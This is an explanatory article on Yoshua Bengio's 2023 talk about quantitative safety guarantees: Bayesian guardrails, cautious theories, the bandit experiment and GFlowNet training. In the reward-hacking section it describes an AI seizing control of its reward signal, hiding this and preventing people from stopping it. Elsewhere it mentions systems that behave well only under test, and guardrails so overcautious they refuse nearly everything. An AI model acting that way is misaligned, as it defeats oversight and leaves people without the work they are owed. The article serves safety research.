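# Yoshua Bengio's 2023 talk on quantitative safety guarantees for AI

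## The talk and its argument for keeping track of uncertainty

Yoshua Bengio is a computer scientist at the University of Montreal and the founder of Mila, an AI research institute there. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data. During 2023 he wrote and testified about the dangers of advanced AI, and on 10 December he gave a talk in New Orleans, *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment* (2023), about alignment, the problem of building AI systems that act as people intend. In the talk, he proposed that an AI should keep track of every theory of the world that fits its data, use all of them to estimate the probability that an action causes harm, and refuse the action if that probability is too high.

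The talk was the keynote of a two-day workshop that FAR AI, a safety research organization, hosted just before the machine learning conference NeurIPS. Tan (2024), in *NOLA Alignment Workshop 2023*, counted 149 participants from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, universities, nonprofits and government agencies. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, recommended $166,500 to support the event. Bengio planned to spend about a third of his time on governance and the rest on the technical proposal. Several listeners spoke up to dispute his premises.

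Much of that proposal was already in Bengio's *AI Scientists*, a blog post he first published in May 2023 and later revised. He also credited Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Russell's book *Human Compatible* recommends that an AI estimate its uncertainty about what people want and act cautiously because of it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, expressed this idea mathematically in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

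Their game, CIRL for short, has two players, a human and a robot, who receive the same reward, a number that measures how well things go for the human. The reward depends on a quantity θ that the human knows and the robot does not. The robot starts with a probability distribution over θ and updates it as it watches the human act. Both players score higher when the robot understands θ, so the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, although the rules mention neither. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that some optimal pair of strategies depends only on the current state of the world and the robot's belief about θ. When a listener asked Bengio what his own scheme added, he said he was uncomfortable with modeling a reward function directly and would rather model the causes behind what people say they want, such as psychology and social norms. Beyond that, he thought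 the open question was mostly how to do the calculation efficiently.

### The governance proposals

Bengio began with coordination, because people could use even a perfectly controllable AI to take power over others. He supports open-source software in general but made an exception for dangerous AI systems. Once a developer releases a system openly, nobody can patch or recall it, and someone may later find a dangerous use for it. He also worried about the opposite extreme, in which one organization in one country has the world's strongest AI. He called this a "single point of failure" because a chief executive or a president could seize the system for private ends, or its operators could lose control of it by mistake, and no one else would have anything comparable to respond with.

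Bengio proposed a middle course between these extremes, a network of laboratories in several democracies. His *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) to a US Senate subcommittee had recommended regulation, safety research, and research on countermeasures, since some people will build dangerous AIs even if it is illegal. His essay *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), in the *Journal of Democracy*, assigns the countermeasures to this network. The labs would be independent nonprofits with mostly public funding, and they would build defensive AIs to protect people against rogue ones. They would share results with one another but withhold many of them from the public, so that if one lab produced a rogue AI, the others would have systems at least as capable. An umbrella organization would set safety standards and work with a global body that included nondemocratic countries. The plan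 depends on the labs being able to build a defensive AI that does not itself turn against people.

One listener asked who would decide which labs may develop frontier AI, and Bengio answered "Democracy", meaning collective decision-making. Another asked how to persuade countries that do not value democracy. He described two levels of cooperation. Democracies would share closely with each other, and a wider agreement with countries such as China and Russia would set up mutual oversight. Like the agreements on nuclear weapons, it would rely on independent inspectors and involve no exchange of secrets. He conceded that this would be imperfect and that every country with the means would prepare its own defenses. A third listener wanted a starting point that included the many people who live outside democracies, and Bengio invited the listener to email a concrete proposal. Software is easier to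 hide than missiles, and he did not explain how inspectors would verify what a lab was training.

In the essay, Bengio also compared a dictator to a machine learning system that considers only one interpretation of reality and acts on it with unwarranted confidence, and democratic decision-making to a system that weighs every plausible interpretation.

### Why a stronger optimizer can be more dangerous

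Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, making actions that earn a high reward more likely. The reward approximates what the designers want but rarely matches it everywhere. Bengio showed the intended reward and the estimated reward as two curves that look alike on any ordinary sample of actions. But a system that searches for the highest point on the estimated curve ends up where the estimate is too high.

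Suppose the estimate is right for all but one of a million possible actions and hugely overrates the remaining one. A check of a thousand random actions has a 0.1% chance of finding the error. An optimizer with enough computing power to score all million actions will choose the overrated one. Researchers call this reward hacking. Bengio compared it to an attack, in which an adversary with more computing power is more likely to find a rare error.

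Bengio took an example from *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022). In his version, which he called a cartoon, people press "+1" on a keyboard when they are pleased with an AI. If the AI treats the key press itself as the reward, it may take control of the keyboard and give itself unlimited points. It then has a reason to hide what it has done and to prevent people from stopping it.

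Cohen and Hutter explain the missing step in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, in The Conversation. They imagine a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is, and an agent that reads the number through a camera. Every past reward fits both the theory that reward follows the number on the box and the theory that it follows the number in the camera's view. The agent can test them by putting a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the paper, so the agent drops the box theory and works to control what is in the camera's view. The argument depends on the agent being advanced, finding both theories plausible, and being able to run the test without risking much reward.

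A listener Bengio called Anca, presumably Anca Dragan, who co-wrote the CIRL paper and spoke at the workshop, objected that a CIRL robot would not behave this way. Such a robot treats the key press as evidence about what the person wants. If it seized the keyboard, it would ruin its only source of evidence, and its expected score would fall. Bengio replied that Cohen had an argument that even a Bayesian agent could settle on the wrong theory. Cohen and colleagues do hold that no observation can refute the theory that the goal was always to have the reward sent, and they list inverse reinforcement learning among the remedies that concern them. The objection seems right for a robot built, as in CIRL, on the fixed assumption that the person's behavior is evidence about what the person wants, but it is less reassuring for an agent that has to learn what its evidence refers to.

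Another, deeper disagreement began when a listener asked how likely it was that reinforcement learning produces an agent that maximizes reward. Bengio thought it currently did not, but said he did not know about the systems of the next few years. He then faced the objection that Cohen's results assume an agent already trying to maximize a long-run sum of rewards, and that reinforcement learning does not produce one. Bengio answered that having something to maximize was the whole point, then admitted he did not understand the objection and suggested continuing in private.

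Alex Turner, a researcher who writes as TurnTrout, made the same case in a 2024 essay. He argued that in current methods the reward roughly controls how strongly each example changes the network, and that it does not follow that the network comes to want reward. Cohen had already answered such objections in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. His test case is an agent that faces one unfamiliar video game after another, with 50 tries at each. Cohen argues that to do well, the agent must work out what produces reward in each new game and then do it, which amounts to pursuing reward deliberately. An agent that has found this strategy effective in games would then discover that it works elsewhere too.

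Cohen's answer is fairly convincing for agents that learn to master many new settings, and less so for a system with one familiar task. But Bengio's argument from the two curves does not depend on who is right. TurnTrout himself discusses a well-known boat in a racing game that circled because training had directly reinforced circling. The boat scored well without doing what the designers intended, even though it had no desire for reward. The objection does weaken the keyboard story, in which the AI schemes to protect its supply of reward.

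### Why one network can be confidently wrong

Bengio would still have objected to AI trained without reinforcement learning. Neural networks are commonly trained by maximum likelihood, which means adjusting the network to give the observed data as high a probability as possible. Many different networks can fit the data equally well, but training produces only one of them. If that network is wrong about a new situation, its output doesn't show that the others would have disagreed. Chatbots already state falsehoods confidently, and an AI that was just as confident about a harmful action could kill people.

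More data removes only part of the ambiguity. Suppose records show that exercise and good mood go together. Exercise may improve mood, or good mood may lead people to exercise, and both theories can give every possible set of records the same probability. An experimenter could distinguish them by intervening, which here means making some people exercise and observing their mood. But people can't intervene on everything, and Bengio gave the sun as an example. Without the necessary experiments, even infinite data can fit several causal theories equally well.

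Bayesian inference is the standard mathematical method for keeping such alternatives in play. A *theory*, as Bengio uses the word, is a candidate explanation of how the world works and of each data point seen so far. Its *prior* is its probability before any data come in, usually higher for simpler theories. Its *likelihood* is the probability that it gives to the data actually observed, and its *posterior* is its probability after the data are in. For a theory θ and data D, Bayes' theorem connects them:

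P(θ | D) ∝ P(θ) × P(D | θ)

In words, the posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood. To compare two theories, one divides one posterior by the other:

P(θ₁ | D) / P(θ₂ | D) = [P(θ₁) / P(θ₂)] × [P(D | θ₁) / P(D | θ₂)]

If every possible record has the same probability under both theories about exercise, the last fraction equals 1 and the ratio of the posteriors stays equal to the ratio of the priors, however many records arrive. Bayesian inference therefore keeps both theories, with their probabilities, for later decisions.

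Bengio used the example of a robot facing two doors to show why keeping track of uncertainty is useful. Two theories fit everything the robot has seen, and each has a posterior probability of 1/2.

| | Left door | Right door |
|---|---|---|
| Theory A | People die | Cake |
| Theory B | Cake | Nothing happens |

A robot that picks one theory at random and trusts it will go right if it picks Theory A and left if it picks Theory B, because that is where each theory predicts cake. People die if the robot picks Theory B while Theory A is true, which has a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 = 25%. A robot that keeps both theories assigns a 50% chance of death to the left door and none to the right door, so it goes right and at worst misses the cake if Theory B is true.

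Uncertainty alone does not make an agent safe. Cohen and Hutter's agent with the camera also considered two theories, but it used them to find out which number to maximize, whereas Bengio's robot avoids any action that either theory predicts would be disastrous. Bengio's example is also easier than real decisions, because the true theory is one of the two the robot considers and one door is safe under both. In practice, exponentially many theories fit the data, too many for any computer to list. Bengio planned to train neural networks called GFlowNets to propose theories in proportion to their posterior probabilities, and to block any action whose estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold.

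### The "AI pure scientist"

An AI that takes no actions would avoid much of this trouble. In the talk, Bengio described an "AI pure scientist", which only proposes theories to explain existing data, like a physicist who never runs an experiment. He distinguished it from an oracle, a system that answers any question.

In the original blog post, the AI scientist both generated theories and answered questions. The revised version of *AI Scientists* splits these tasks between two networks. The "AI Scientist" generates theories according to their posterior probability, and the second network learns from those theories to answer questions. Bengio named the second network the "AI Agent" because a user can ask it how to achieve a goal and then act on the answer. If the question included sensor readings, the answers could control a machine directly. The AI Scientist has no goals and makes no plans.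 It could produce short, readable theories, comparable to scientific papers, on subjects such as disease or climate.

Bengio nevertheless called the pure scientist an incomplete solution. He thought defense against hostile AIs would probably require an agent that could fight them in real time, which a theory generator cannot do. The safety of the blog post's design also depends on people choosing not to use the theory generator to train the question-answering network, which is a fairly short step for anyone who has the generator.

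He therefore wanted a method that would make agents safe as well, and that would become safer as computing power grew. He had already contrasted this aim with arguments that reinforcement learning becomes less safe with more computing power in *Mathematical challenges towards safe AI* (Bengio, 2023), the abstract of a lecture for a meeting in Montreal in early December. In the New Orleans talk, he explained that a network could be trained on an objective for which zero training error means reproducing the Bayesian posterior exactly. A larger network with more training should come closer to zero error, and its estimates of harm should then come closer to those of an ideal reasoner with the same data and prior. But the mathematical guarantee applies only at zero error, and a network that stops short of it may have missed the one theory that predicts a catastrophe.

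## Blocking actions by their estimated probability of harm

Bengio's threshold rule uses the probability that each proposed action will cause harm, given the context and all the data the AI has seen. *Harm* here is a yes-or-no event, the violation of a safety requirement. A *guardrail* is a check that runs before each action and can block it.

Each theory gives its own probability of harm, and the estimate is the average of these probabilities, weighted by the theories' posteriors. For a context c, an action a, data D and theories θ:

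P(harm | c, a, D) = Σ P(θ | D) × P(harm | c, a, θ, D)

Statisticians call this averaging *marginalization*. For the robot facing two doors, it gave the left door a 50% chance of death.

In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* (2024), Bengio describes the tests that developers already run before releasing AI systems as spot checks. A system that passes may still be dangerous, because real use differs from the test or because the system recognizes the test and behaves well until it ends. A guardrail instead estimates the risk of each action just before the AI takes it.

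### When the true theory is in the minority

Near the end of the talk, Bengio pointed out a flaw in his own rule. The correct theory might be "alone in its gang" in predicting a catastrophe, and the average would then be low. Suppose three theories fit the data:

| | Posterior | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| Theory 2 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.0008 |
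| Theory 3 | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.018 |

The products add up to 0.0197, or about 2%, so a guardrail with a 5% threshold allows the action. If Theory 3 is true, the action has a 90% chance of causing harm. For someone with exactly these beliefs, 2% is the right estimate, and a 1% threshold would have blocked the action. But the estimate depends almost entirely on the 0.02 posterior for Theory 3. If the network had put that posterior at 0.002, the average would have been about 0.35%.

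Bengio's remedy was to search for a *cautious theory*, one that is still plausible given the data and predicts a high probability of harm. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* (February 2024), he reasons that the correct theory is among the plausible ones, so if no plausible theory predicts harm, the correct one doesn't either, and the action is safe. He compares the search to the way a person hesitates when a believable worst case comes to mind.

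To find such a theory, the AI could assume that the action did cause harm and sample the theories that would best explain the harm. Under the post's test, an action is blocked if any theory has P(θ, harm | a, c, D) above a threshold. This probability is the product in the last column of the table. The average is the sum of these products, so no single product can exceed it. With the same 5% threshold, the new test would therefore be more permissive than the old one and would allow the action in the example. It would block the action because of Theory 3 only if the threshold were below 1.8%.

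### Two theorems about cautious theories

Later that year, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) proved in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* that a cautious theory can give an upper limit on the true risk. They presented the work at the 2025 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. They ask the reader to imagine a committee whose members hold different theories that fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee acts on its highest estimate of harm, the true risk can't be higher than that estimate. Real theories aren't equally plausible, so the theorems need a rule for which ones to include.

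Their Proposition 3.3 covers independent data, meaning that every observation comes from the same unchanging source and doesn't depend on the others. The set of theories must be countable, no two theories may give the same probabilities to all observations, and the true theory θ* must have a nonzero prior. Let θ̃ be the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm probability. Then, with probability 1, there is a point in the stream of data after which

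P(harm | c, a, θ*, D) ≤ P(harm | c, a, θ̃, D)

The proof starts from the fact that, with enough data, the true theory has the highest posterior. If another theory has a larger product, it must predict a higher probability of harm, because its posterior is lower. In the example, θ̃ is Theory 3, so the guardrail uses 0.9 and blocks the action.

The theorem gives no estimate of how much data is enough. Once there is enough, it may add little, because the posterior of the true theory approaches 1, so the ordinary average also approaches the true risk. Its conditions exclude the two theories about exercise and mood, which passive observation could never tell apart. An AI that acts in the world also changes the data it sees, so its observations aren't independent.

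Proposition 4.5 drops the requirements that the data be independent and the theories distinguishable. The designers choose a number α between 0 and 1 and rank the theories by posterior. They keep a theory if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. They also choose δ, the probability of failure they will accept. If α < δ × P(θ*), where P(θ*) is the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

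P(harm | c, a, θ*, D) ≤ the highest P(harm | c, a, θ, D) among the theories kept

This holds for all times and all actions at once, so δ covers the whole history and not just one decision.

Misleading data can lower the posterior of the true theory for a while, but the probability that it ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. The proof depends on this bound. Bengio and colleagues compare the inverse of the posterior to a stock whose price is never expected to rise. The chance that such a stock ever reaches ten times its starting price is at most one in ten, since otherwise people could make money on average by buying it and selling if it reached that price. If the posterior stays above δ times the prior, it also stays above α, so the designers keep the true theory.

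The posterior of the true theory can fall almost to the theorem's floor. Suppose the true theory has a prior of 0.2 and gives the first observation a probability of 10%, while its only rival gives it 100%. If both theories treat all later observations as coin flips, the true theory's posterior falls to about 0.024 and stays there. With δ = 0.1, the floor is 0.02.

In the three-theory example, α = 0.01 keeps Theory 3, because its probability of 0.02 is more than 0.01 times the total of 1. The highest harm probability is then 0.9, so the guardrail blocks the action. With α = 0.05, Theory 3 drops out, the highest remaining harm probability is 0.01, and the guardrail allows the action. If δ is 0.1 and the true theory had a prior of 0.2, α must be below 0.02, so the theorem covers only α = 0.01. For it to cover α = 0.05, the designers would have to accept a failure probability of more than 25%.

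### Choosing the prior

The designers don't know which theory is true, so they don't know its prior and can't be sure that their α is small enough. A listener at the talk asked how to get a good prior and how to make sure it doesn't give zero probability to theories that predict danger. Bengio answered that the set of theories should have no fixed size. It could contain all computer programs, however long, with different weights for different programs. He added that ordinary neural networks already have implicit priors, because their architecture and training favor simpler solutions, and that researchers can compare priors by how well the resulting models predict new data. The listener objected that nobody can check an implicit prior for missing theories. Bengio agreed that his method would need explicit priors.

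The February post proposes a prior proportional to 2^−L, where L is the length of the theory's description in bits, so every theory gets some probability but long ones get very little. A true theory that takes 100 bits to describe, about a dozen characters of text, has a prior of roughly 10^−30. With δ = 0.1, α must then be below about 10^−31, and an enormous number of theories could pass such a test. Bengio expects published theories to get higher priors, since the AI can describe them briefly by citing the paper or encyclopedia entry, but this helps only if someone has already published the right theory.

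Leaving out the true theory altogether can be worse. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an AI that sees flips of a fair coin but has only two theories, such as that heads comes up 60% of the time or 40% of the time. As the flips continue, the AI becomes nearly certain of one theory and then of the other, infinitely often. But a complete and correct theory of the world is too large to compute with, so they hope to find bounds that need only partial explanations.

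### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a bandit, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among slot-machine arms with unknown payouts. There were ten arms, and the agent knew which of ten features each one had. A hidden vector of ten zeros and ones determined which features counted toward the reward, and an arm's average reward was the number of those features it had. Random noise changed each payout. There were 2^10 = 1,024 possible hidden vectors, few enough for exact Bayesian calculation, and the agent began by treating them all as equally likely.

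The agent tended to choose arms with high expected rewards. But if a reward exceeded a limit, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. The experimenters set the limit at the average reward they would expect from the best arm, so the most rewarding arms were also the most dangerous. An episode also ended after 25 steps or when the guardrail rejected every arm. The experimenters compared four kinds of guardrail over 10,000 episodes, with several thresholds for the estimated probability of an explosion.

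| Guardrail | Source of the harm estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Cheating" | The true hidden vector | Almost no deaths at low thresholds, many at 10% |
| Average | All vectors, weighted by posterior | No deaths at low thresholds, frequent deaths at higher ones, and generally less reward than cheating |
| Proposition 3.3 | The vector with the largest product of posterior and harm | Very cautious, much like Proposition 4.5 with a small α |
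| Proposition 4.5 | The most pessimistic vector kept | Few deaths and little reward with α near 0; frequent deaths with α near 1 |

Even with perfect knowledge, the agent wasn't safe at the 10% threshold, because risk accumulates over the steps of an episode. If each of the 25 steps has a 10% chance of an explosion, the agent's chance of surviving the episode is 0.9^25, or about 7%. Keeping the risk for a whole episode below 1% would require a limit of about 0.04% per step.

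Larger systems have the same problem. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on verifying agents built from language models, describes run-time monitoring as the most mature approach and the only one with demonstrated use in production. However, the guarantees from monitoring cover only one step or a short sequence of steps. In one of the studies, blocking most of the individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead to a safely completed task. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that many acceptable steps could combine into an unacceptable risk, and they suggest dividing a fixed risk budget among the steps.

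The experiment does not show that searching for a cautious theory works better than averaging. With an intermediate α, the Proposition 4.5 guardrail performed much like averaging, sometimes with more deaths and less reward and sometimes the reverse. With a larger α, the agent took more risks and at first earned more, but at the 10% threshold it eventually died too early to collect the rewards.

Proposition 4.5 also covered little of the range of α. Every hidden vector had a prior of 1/1,024, so the proposition guarantees nothing once α exceeds about 0.001. The guardrail overestimated the risk much more often than the proposition required. But with a large α, it usually underestimated the risk of arms with a 50% chance of exploding. Most of its overestimates were for the less dangerous arms, where they mattered less.

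### Would the AI refuse everything?

A guardrail that uses the most pessimistic plausible theory may block nearly every action. One such theory is that harm follows whenever an AI does something people don't understand. If people have only ever let the AI take actions they understood, this theory fits the data as well as the truth does. It is also short, so its prior isn't especially low. A guardrail with a small α would count it as plausible and block every action that people don't understand. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among their open problems and accept that some simple theories might wrongly predict harm however much data the AI has.

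Designers can loosen either threshold and choose different values for different situations. But with a larger α, the theorem may no longer apply to the guardrail. A company whose AI refuses to do anything useful would also be tempted to keep loosening the thresholds until the AI becomes useful.

Another remedy is a mentor who demonstrates safe actions. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), Cohen and Hutter designed an agent that plans for the worst case among its plausible models of the world and can defer to a mentor. They proved that it eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and that with enough pessimism it very probably avoids causing unprecedented kinds of events. This is the best evidence that a cautious agent can still be useful. However, they can compute the agent's choices only when its set of models is very simple, and a company may want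 an AI that does much better than its mentor.

One could also accept some indecision in early systems. An AI that does nothing when every option looks risky shouldn't take control of a burning airplane, but it could still help to invent new technology or design a better successor. Such indecision seems reasonable in a research assistant but is harder to accept in the defensive AIs that Bengio wanted, which would have to act even when every option looked risky.

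In an emergency, doing nothing can also cause harm. The talk's rule would block an attempt to land the burning airplane if the chance of a crash exceeded the threshold, even if the airplane would certainly crash otherwise. The guardrail in the 2026 paper compares the risk of acting with the risk of abstaining and blocks an action only if it raises the risk by too much, so it would allow the landing attempt. The paper assumes that abstaining is normally the safe choice, and leaves the threshold for other situations to separate analysis.

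### Guaranteed safe AI

Bengio's guardrail belongs to a family of proposals that *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named and defined. Bengio and Russell were among the co-authors. A guaranteed safe system has three parts: a *world model* that predicts what the AI's outputs will do, a *safety specification* that states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* that gives a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. In Bengio's scheme, the posterior over theories is the world model, the definition of harm is the specification, and the guardrail is the verifier.

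Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0, for no quantitative guarantee, to 10, for a proof that people can read and check. At level 6, the verifier uses probabilistic inference that would cover every case if it ran forever. At level 9, it gives a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure, or proves that the probability is zero. They consider levels 8 to 10 necessary for strong guarantees. Proposition 4.5 comes close to level 9 when the posteriors are exact and α is small enough, apart from its failure probability δ. The scheme seems closer to level 6 when it uses a neural network that only approaches the right posteriors as computing power grows.

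Formal verification aims for the top of this scale, a mathematical proof that the system meets its specification for every input the model allows. In his February post, Bengio writes that it would be better still if a network could prove that no cautious theory exists for a proposed action, an approach he credits to Dalrymple. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency funds related work through *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million program that now aims to have teams of AI agents model and verify critical software and the physical systems it controls.

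A safety case is an argument that a system is safe enough to use, and it can combine theorems with assumptions that need other support. In an Alignment Forum post introducing *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* (2024), a co-author described the ambition as "a safety case involving proofs" and not "a formal proof of safety". For Bengio's guardrail, the paper's theorems would show that the rule limits the risk if the posteriors and harm estimates are right. Developers would need separate evidence that the network's estimates are accurate. The co-author expected readers to object that obtaining such a Bayesian oracle is the hard part, and agreed.

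## Training neural networks to represent many theories

The bandit experiment could use exact posteriors because it had only 1,024 hidden vectors, but a realistic AI would have to consider far too many theories to list. Bengio explained that scoring a single theory is fairly easy. The score is the theory's prior times its likelihood, and a computer can estimate it from small batches of the data. It is hard to sample theories at random according to their posteriors, and also hard to marginalize, which requires a sum over all theories.

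The standard method for both is Markov chain Monte Carlo, or MCMC. The computer starts with one theory and keeps trying small random changes to it. In a common version, it accepts every change that raises the score and occasionally accepts one that lowers it. In the long run, the time it spends on each theory is proportional to its posterior probability, so it can answer a question by averaging over the theories it has visited.

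Good theories often form separate clusters, called modes. If the theories between two modes are a billion times less probable than those in the modes, the computer may need around a billion steps to get from one mode to the other. Until it does, its answers leave out every theory in the second mode.

Bengio thought a neural network could do better than MCMC if the modes follow a pattern. He showed three bumps arranged like the corners of a rectangle, with a question mark where the fourth would be. A network that has learned the pattern can propose the fourth, and the computer can check the proposal by scoring it. The network only has to be right often enough to find most of the modes in a reasonable number of tries. If there is no pattern, the network has no advantage over MCMC.

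This approach, called *amortized inference*, trains a neural network in advance to give approximate posterior answers quickly. MCMC has to run again for each question, while the network needs only one pass. Amortized inference could also help with marginalization. An average over 1% of the modes could be almost entirely wrong, but a network that has learned how the modes are arranged might give a good answer without sampling the rest.

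### The training rule

Let x be a question or context, y a theory, and R(x, y) the theory's score. The network has two outputs: π(y | x), the probability that it proposes theory y, and S(x), its estimate of the total score of all theories. Bengio's rule is that for every x and y,

π(y | x) × S(x) = R(x, y)

If one adds up both sides over all theories, the left side becomes S(x), because the probabilities sum to 1. S(x) must therefore equal the total score. Dividing the rule by S(x) then gives π(y | x) = R(x, y) / S(x), which is the posterior by Bayes' theorem. Training penalizes violations of the rule with the loss

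[log π(y | x) + log S(x) − log R(x, y)]²

Suppose two theories have scores of 0.06 and 0.02. The correct total is 0.08, so the posteriors are 0.75 and 0.25. The table compares this solution with a network that never proposes the second theory.

| | Score | Correct π | Correct π × 0.08 | Faulty π | Faulty π × 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | 0.06 | 0.75 | 0.06 | 1 | 0.06 |
| Theory 2 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

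The faulty network satisfies the rule for Theory 1. If it trains only on theories it proposes, its loss is zero and training does not correct it. Theory 2 is then a *missing mode*, a theory or cluster of theories that the trained network never proposes despite its high posterior probability.

The mistake also distorts the estimate of harm, because the separate question-answering network would learn from one sampled theory at a time. Suppose Theory 1 predicts no harm and Theory 2 predicts a 90% chance of harm. With correct sampling, harm occurs in 0.25 × 0.9 = 22.5% of the training examples, so that network learns to answer 22.5%. With the faulty sampler, it learns to answer 0%.

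The rule must hold for every theory, so developers can train on theories drawn by any sampler that gives each one some chance. Bengio's group used the network's own sampler at a higher temperature, which draws unlikely theories more often. A temperature of 2, for example, takes the square root of each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. If the network gives Theory 2 a probability of one in a million, this sampler draws it about once in a thousand tries. The loss on Theory 2 is then about 160, which produces a strong correction to the network. Common alternatives train only on the current sampler's proposals, so they may never draw Theory 2 and correct the error.

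### Building theories step by step

A theory is usually too complicated to produce in one step. A *GFlowNet*, or generative flow network, builds an object piece by piece and is trained to produce each finished object with probability proportional to its score. Bengio's main example was a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and no loops. The network starts with a graph that has no arrows, and at each step it either adds one or stops.

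The same graph can arise in several ways, because the network can add its arrows in any order. A graph with k arrows has k! possible orders, so one can give each order an equal share of the graph's score:

S × P(order) = R(graph) / k!

P(order) is the probability that the network adds the arrows in that order and then stops. Summing over all k! orders gives S × π(graph) = R(graph), the same rule as before.

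*Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks* (Deleu, Góis and colleagues, 2022) applied this idea in a system called DAG-GFlowNet. Bengio, a co-author, cited the paper in the talk as the first to apply the idea to Bayesian posteriors. The system's loss compares each graph with the same graph plus one arrow. For the models used in the paper, the difference in score depends only on the variable that the new arrow points to, so it is quick to compute. The system also blocks any arrow that would create a loop.

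They first tested it on problems with five variables, which allow 29,281 graphs, few enough to score them all. They generated 100 data points from each of 20 random graphs. The network's probabilities closely matched the exact ones, both for which arrows were present and for which variables influenced others through a chain of arrows. This is good evidence that the method works when the space of theories is small.

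With 20 variables, there are about 2 × 10^72 possible graphs, so nobody can compute the posterior by listing them. Deleu and colleagues instead measured how well each method recovered the graph that generated the data, and DAG-GFlowNet was competitive with the other methods. With 50 variables, it was still competitive, but its results varied more, partly because the network didn't fit its training rule well.

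They also used measurements of 11 proteins in 853 human immune cells, and compared the results with a reference graph of 17 arrows from earlier biological research. The first measure counts how many arrows one must add, remove or reverse to turn a sampled graph into the reference. The second, AUROC, is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen arrow from the reference above a randomly chosen arrow that isn't in it, so random guessing gives 0.5.

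| Method | Average arrows | Average changes needed | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAG-GFlowNet | 11.25 | 22.88 | 0.541 |
| MC³ (MCMC) | 10.96 | 22.66 | 0.508 |
| Gadget (MCMC) | 10.59 | 21.77 | 0.479 |
| Bootstrap GES | 11.11 | 23.07 | 0.548 |
| Bootstrap PC | 7.83 | 20.65 | 0.520 |
| DiBS (variational) | 12.62 | 23.32 | 0.518 |
| BCD Nets (variational) | 4.14 | 18.14 | 0.510 |

These results are weak evidence about which method is best. Every method performed close to chance, and an empty graph would have needed only 17 changes, fewer than any of them. The reference may also be incomplete. BCD Nets needed the fewest changes of the methods, but its 1,000 samples contained only two different graphs. DAG-GFlowNet found a variety of plausible graphs, which is more useful for a system meant to track uncertainty.

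A test that included experiments on the cells was more informative. With 5,400 measurements, the exact posterior had an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.700 for DAG-GFlowNet and 0.665 for MCMC. DAG-GFlowNet did better than MCMC but was well short of exact inference, even with only 11 variables.

DAG-GFlowNet works only with models that have a formula for averaging over the strengths of the causal effects, and few kinds of model do. Deleu, Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Bayesian Inference of Graphical Structure and Parameters*, removed this restriction with JSP-GFN, which samples the strengths along with the graph. On five-variable problems, its arrow probabilities had a correlation of 0.998 with the exact ones, compared with 0.819 for the best alternative. On a problem with 61 genes, it predicted new data better than the two MCMC methods they tried.

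On larger problems, the researchers checked whether the graphs that JSP-GFN sampled had probabilities in line with their scores. With 100 data points, the two largely agreed, which suggested that the network was accurate "*at least* around the modes it captures". The check can't find modes the network missed, because it uses the network's own samples. The agreement was worse with the full set of 4,200 protein measurements than with 100 of them.

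Deleu's doctoral thesis, *Generative Flow Networks* (2024), which Bengio supervised, explains why more data can make training harder. As data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on a few theories, and one extra arrow can change a graph's score enormously. The network has to reproduce these jumps. Developers could shrink the differences in score, but the network would then learn a different distribution. They could instead start with smaller differences and gradually restore the true scores. The problem affects GFlowNets for Bayesian inference in general, and is serious for an AI that should learn from most of human knowledge.

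### Whether a small loss means an accurate sampler

Bengio's claim that more computing power would bring more safety relies on a theorem about zero loss, but a network with a low average loss can still have a large error. Suppose the network in the two-theory example gives Theory 2 a probability of one in a million and estimates the total score as 0.06. Its average loss on its own samples is only about 0.0002, even though Theory 2 has a posterior probability of 25%.

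Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, proved a bound that makes this problem precise. They measure the distance between the network's distribution and the correct one by adding the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, in both directions. In terms of the loss above, their result is

distance ≤ c × √(coverage ratio × average loss)

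Here c measures the total disagreement between the network's probabilities and the correct ones, and is at most 2 when the loss applies to complete sequences of steps. The coverage ratio is large when training rarely visits the places where the two disagree. In the example, half of the disagreement concerns Theory 2, which the network draws once in a million tries, so the ratio is 500,000. The bound is about 4.5 and the actual distance is about 3.2. A perfect sampler would have a distance of 0. If training drew both theories equally often, the ratio would be 1 and the average loss would be about 81, so developers could see that something was wrong.

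A small loss is therefore reassuring only if training has covered the right theories. But developers can't calculate the coverage ratio unless they already know where the network is wrong. Hu and colleagues also proved that, under further assumptions, the average loss falls in inverse proportion to the number of training steps, until it reaches a floor that depends on what the network can represent. They acknowledge that their conditions, including coverage, still need checking for real neural networks.

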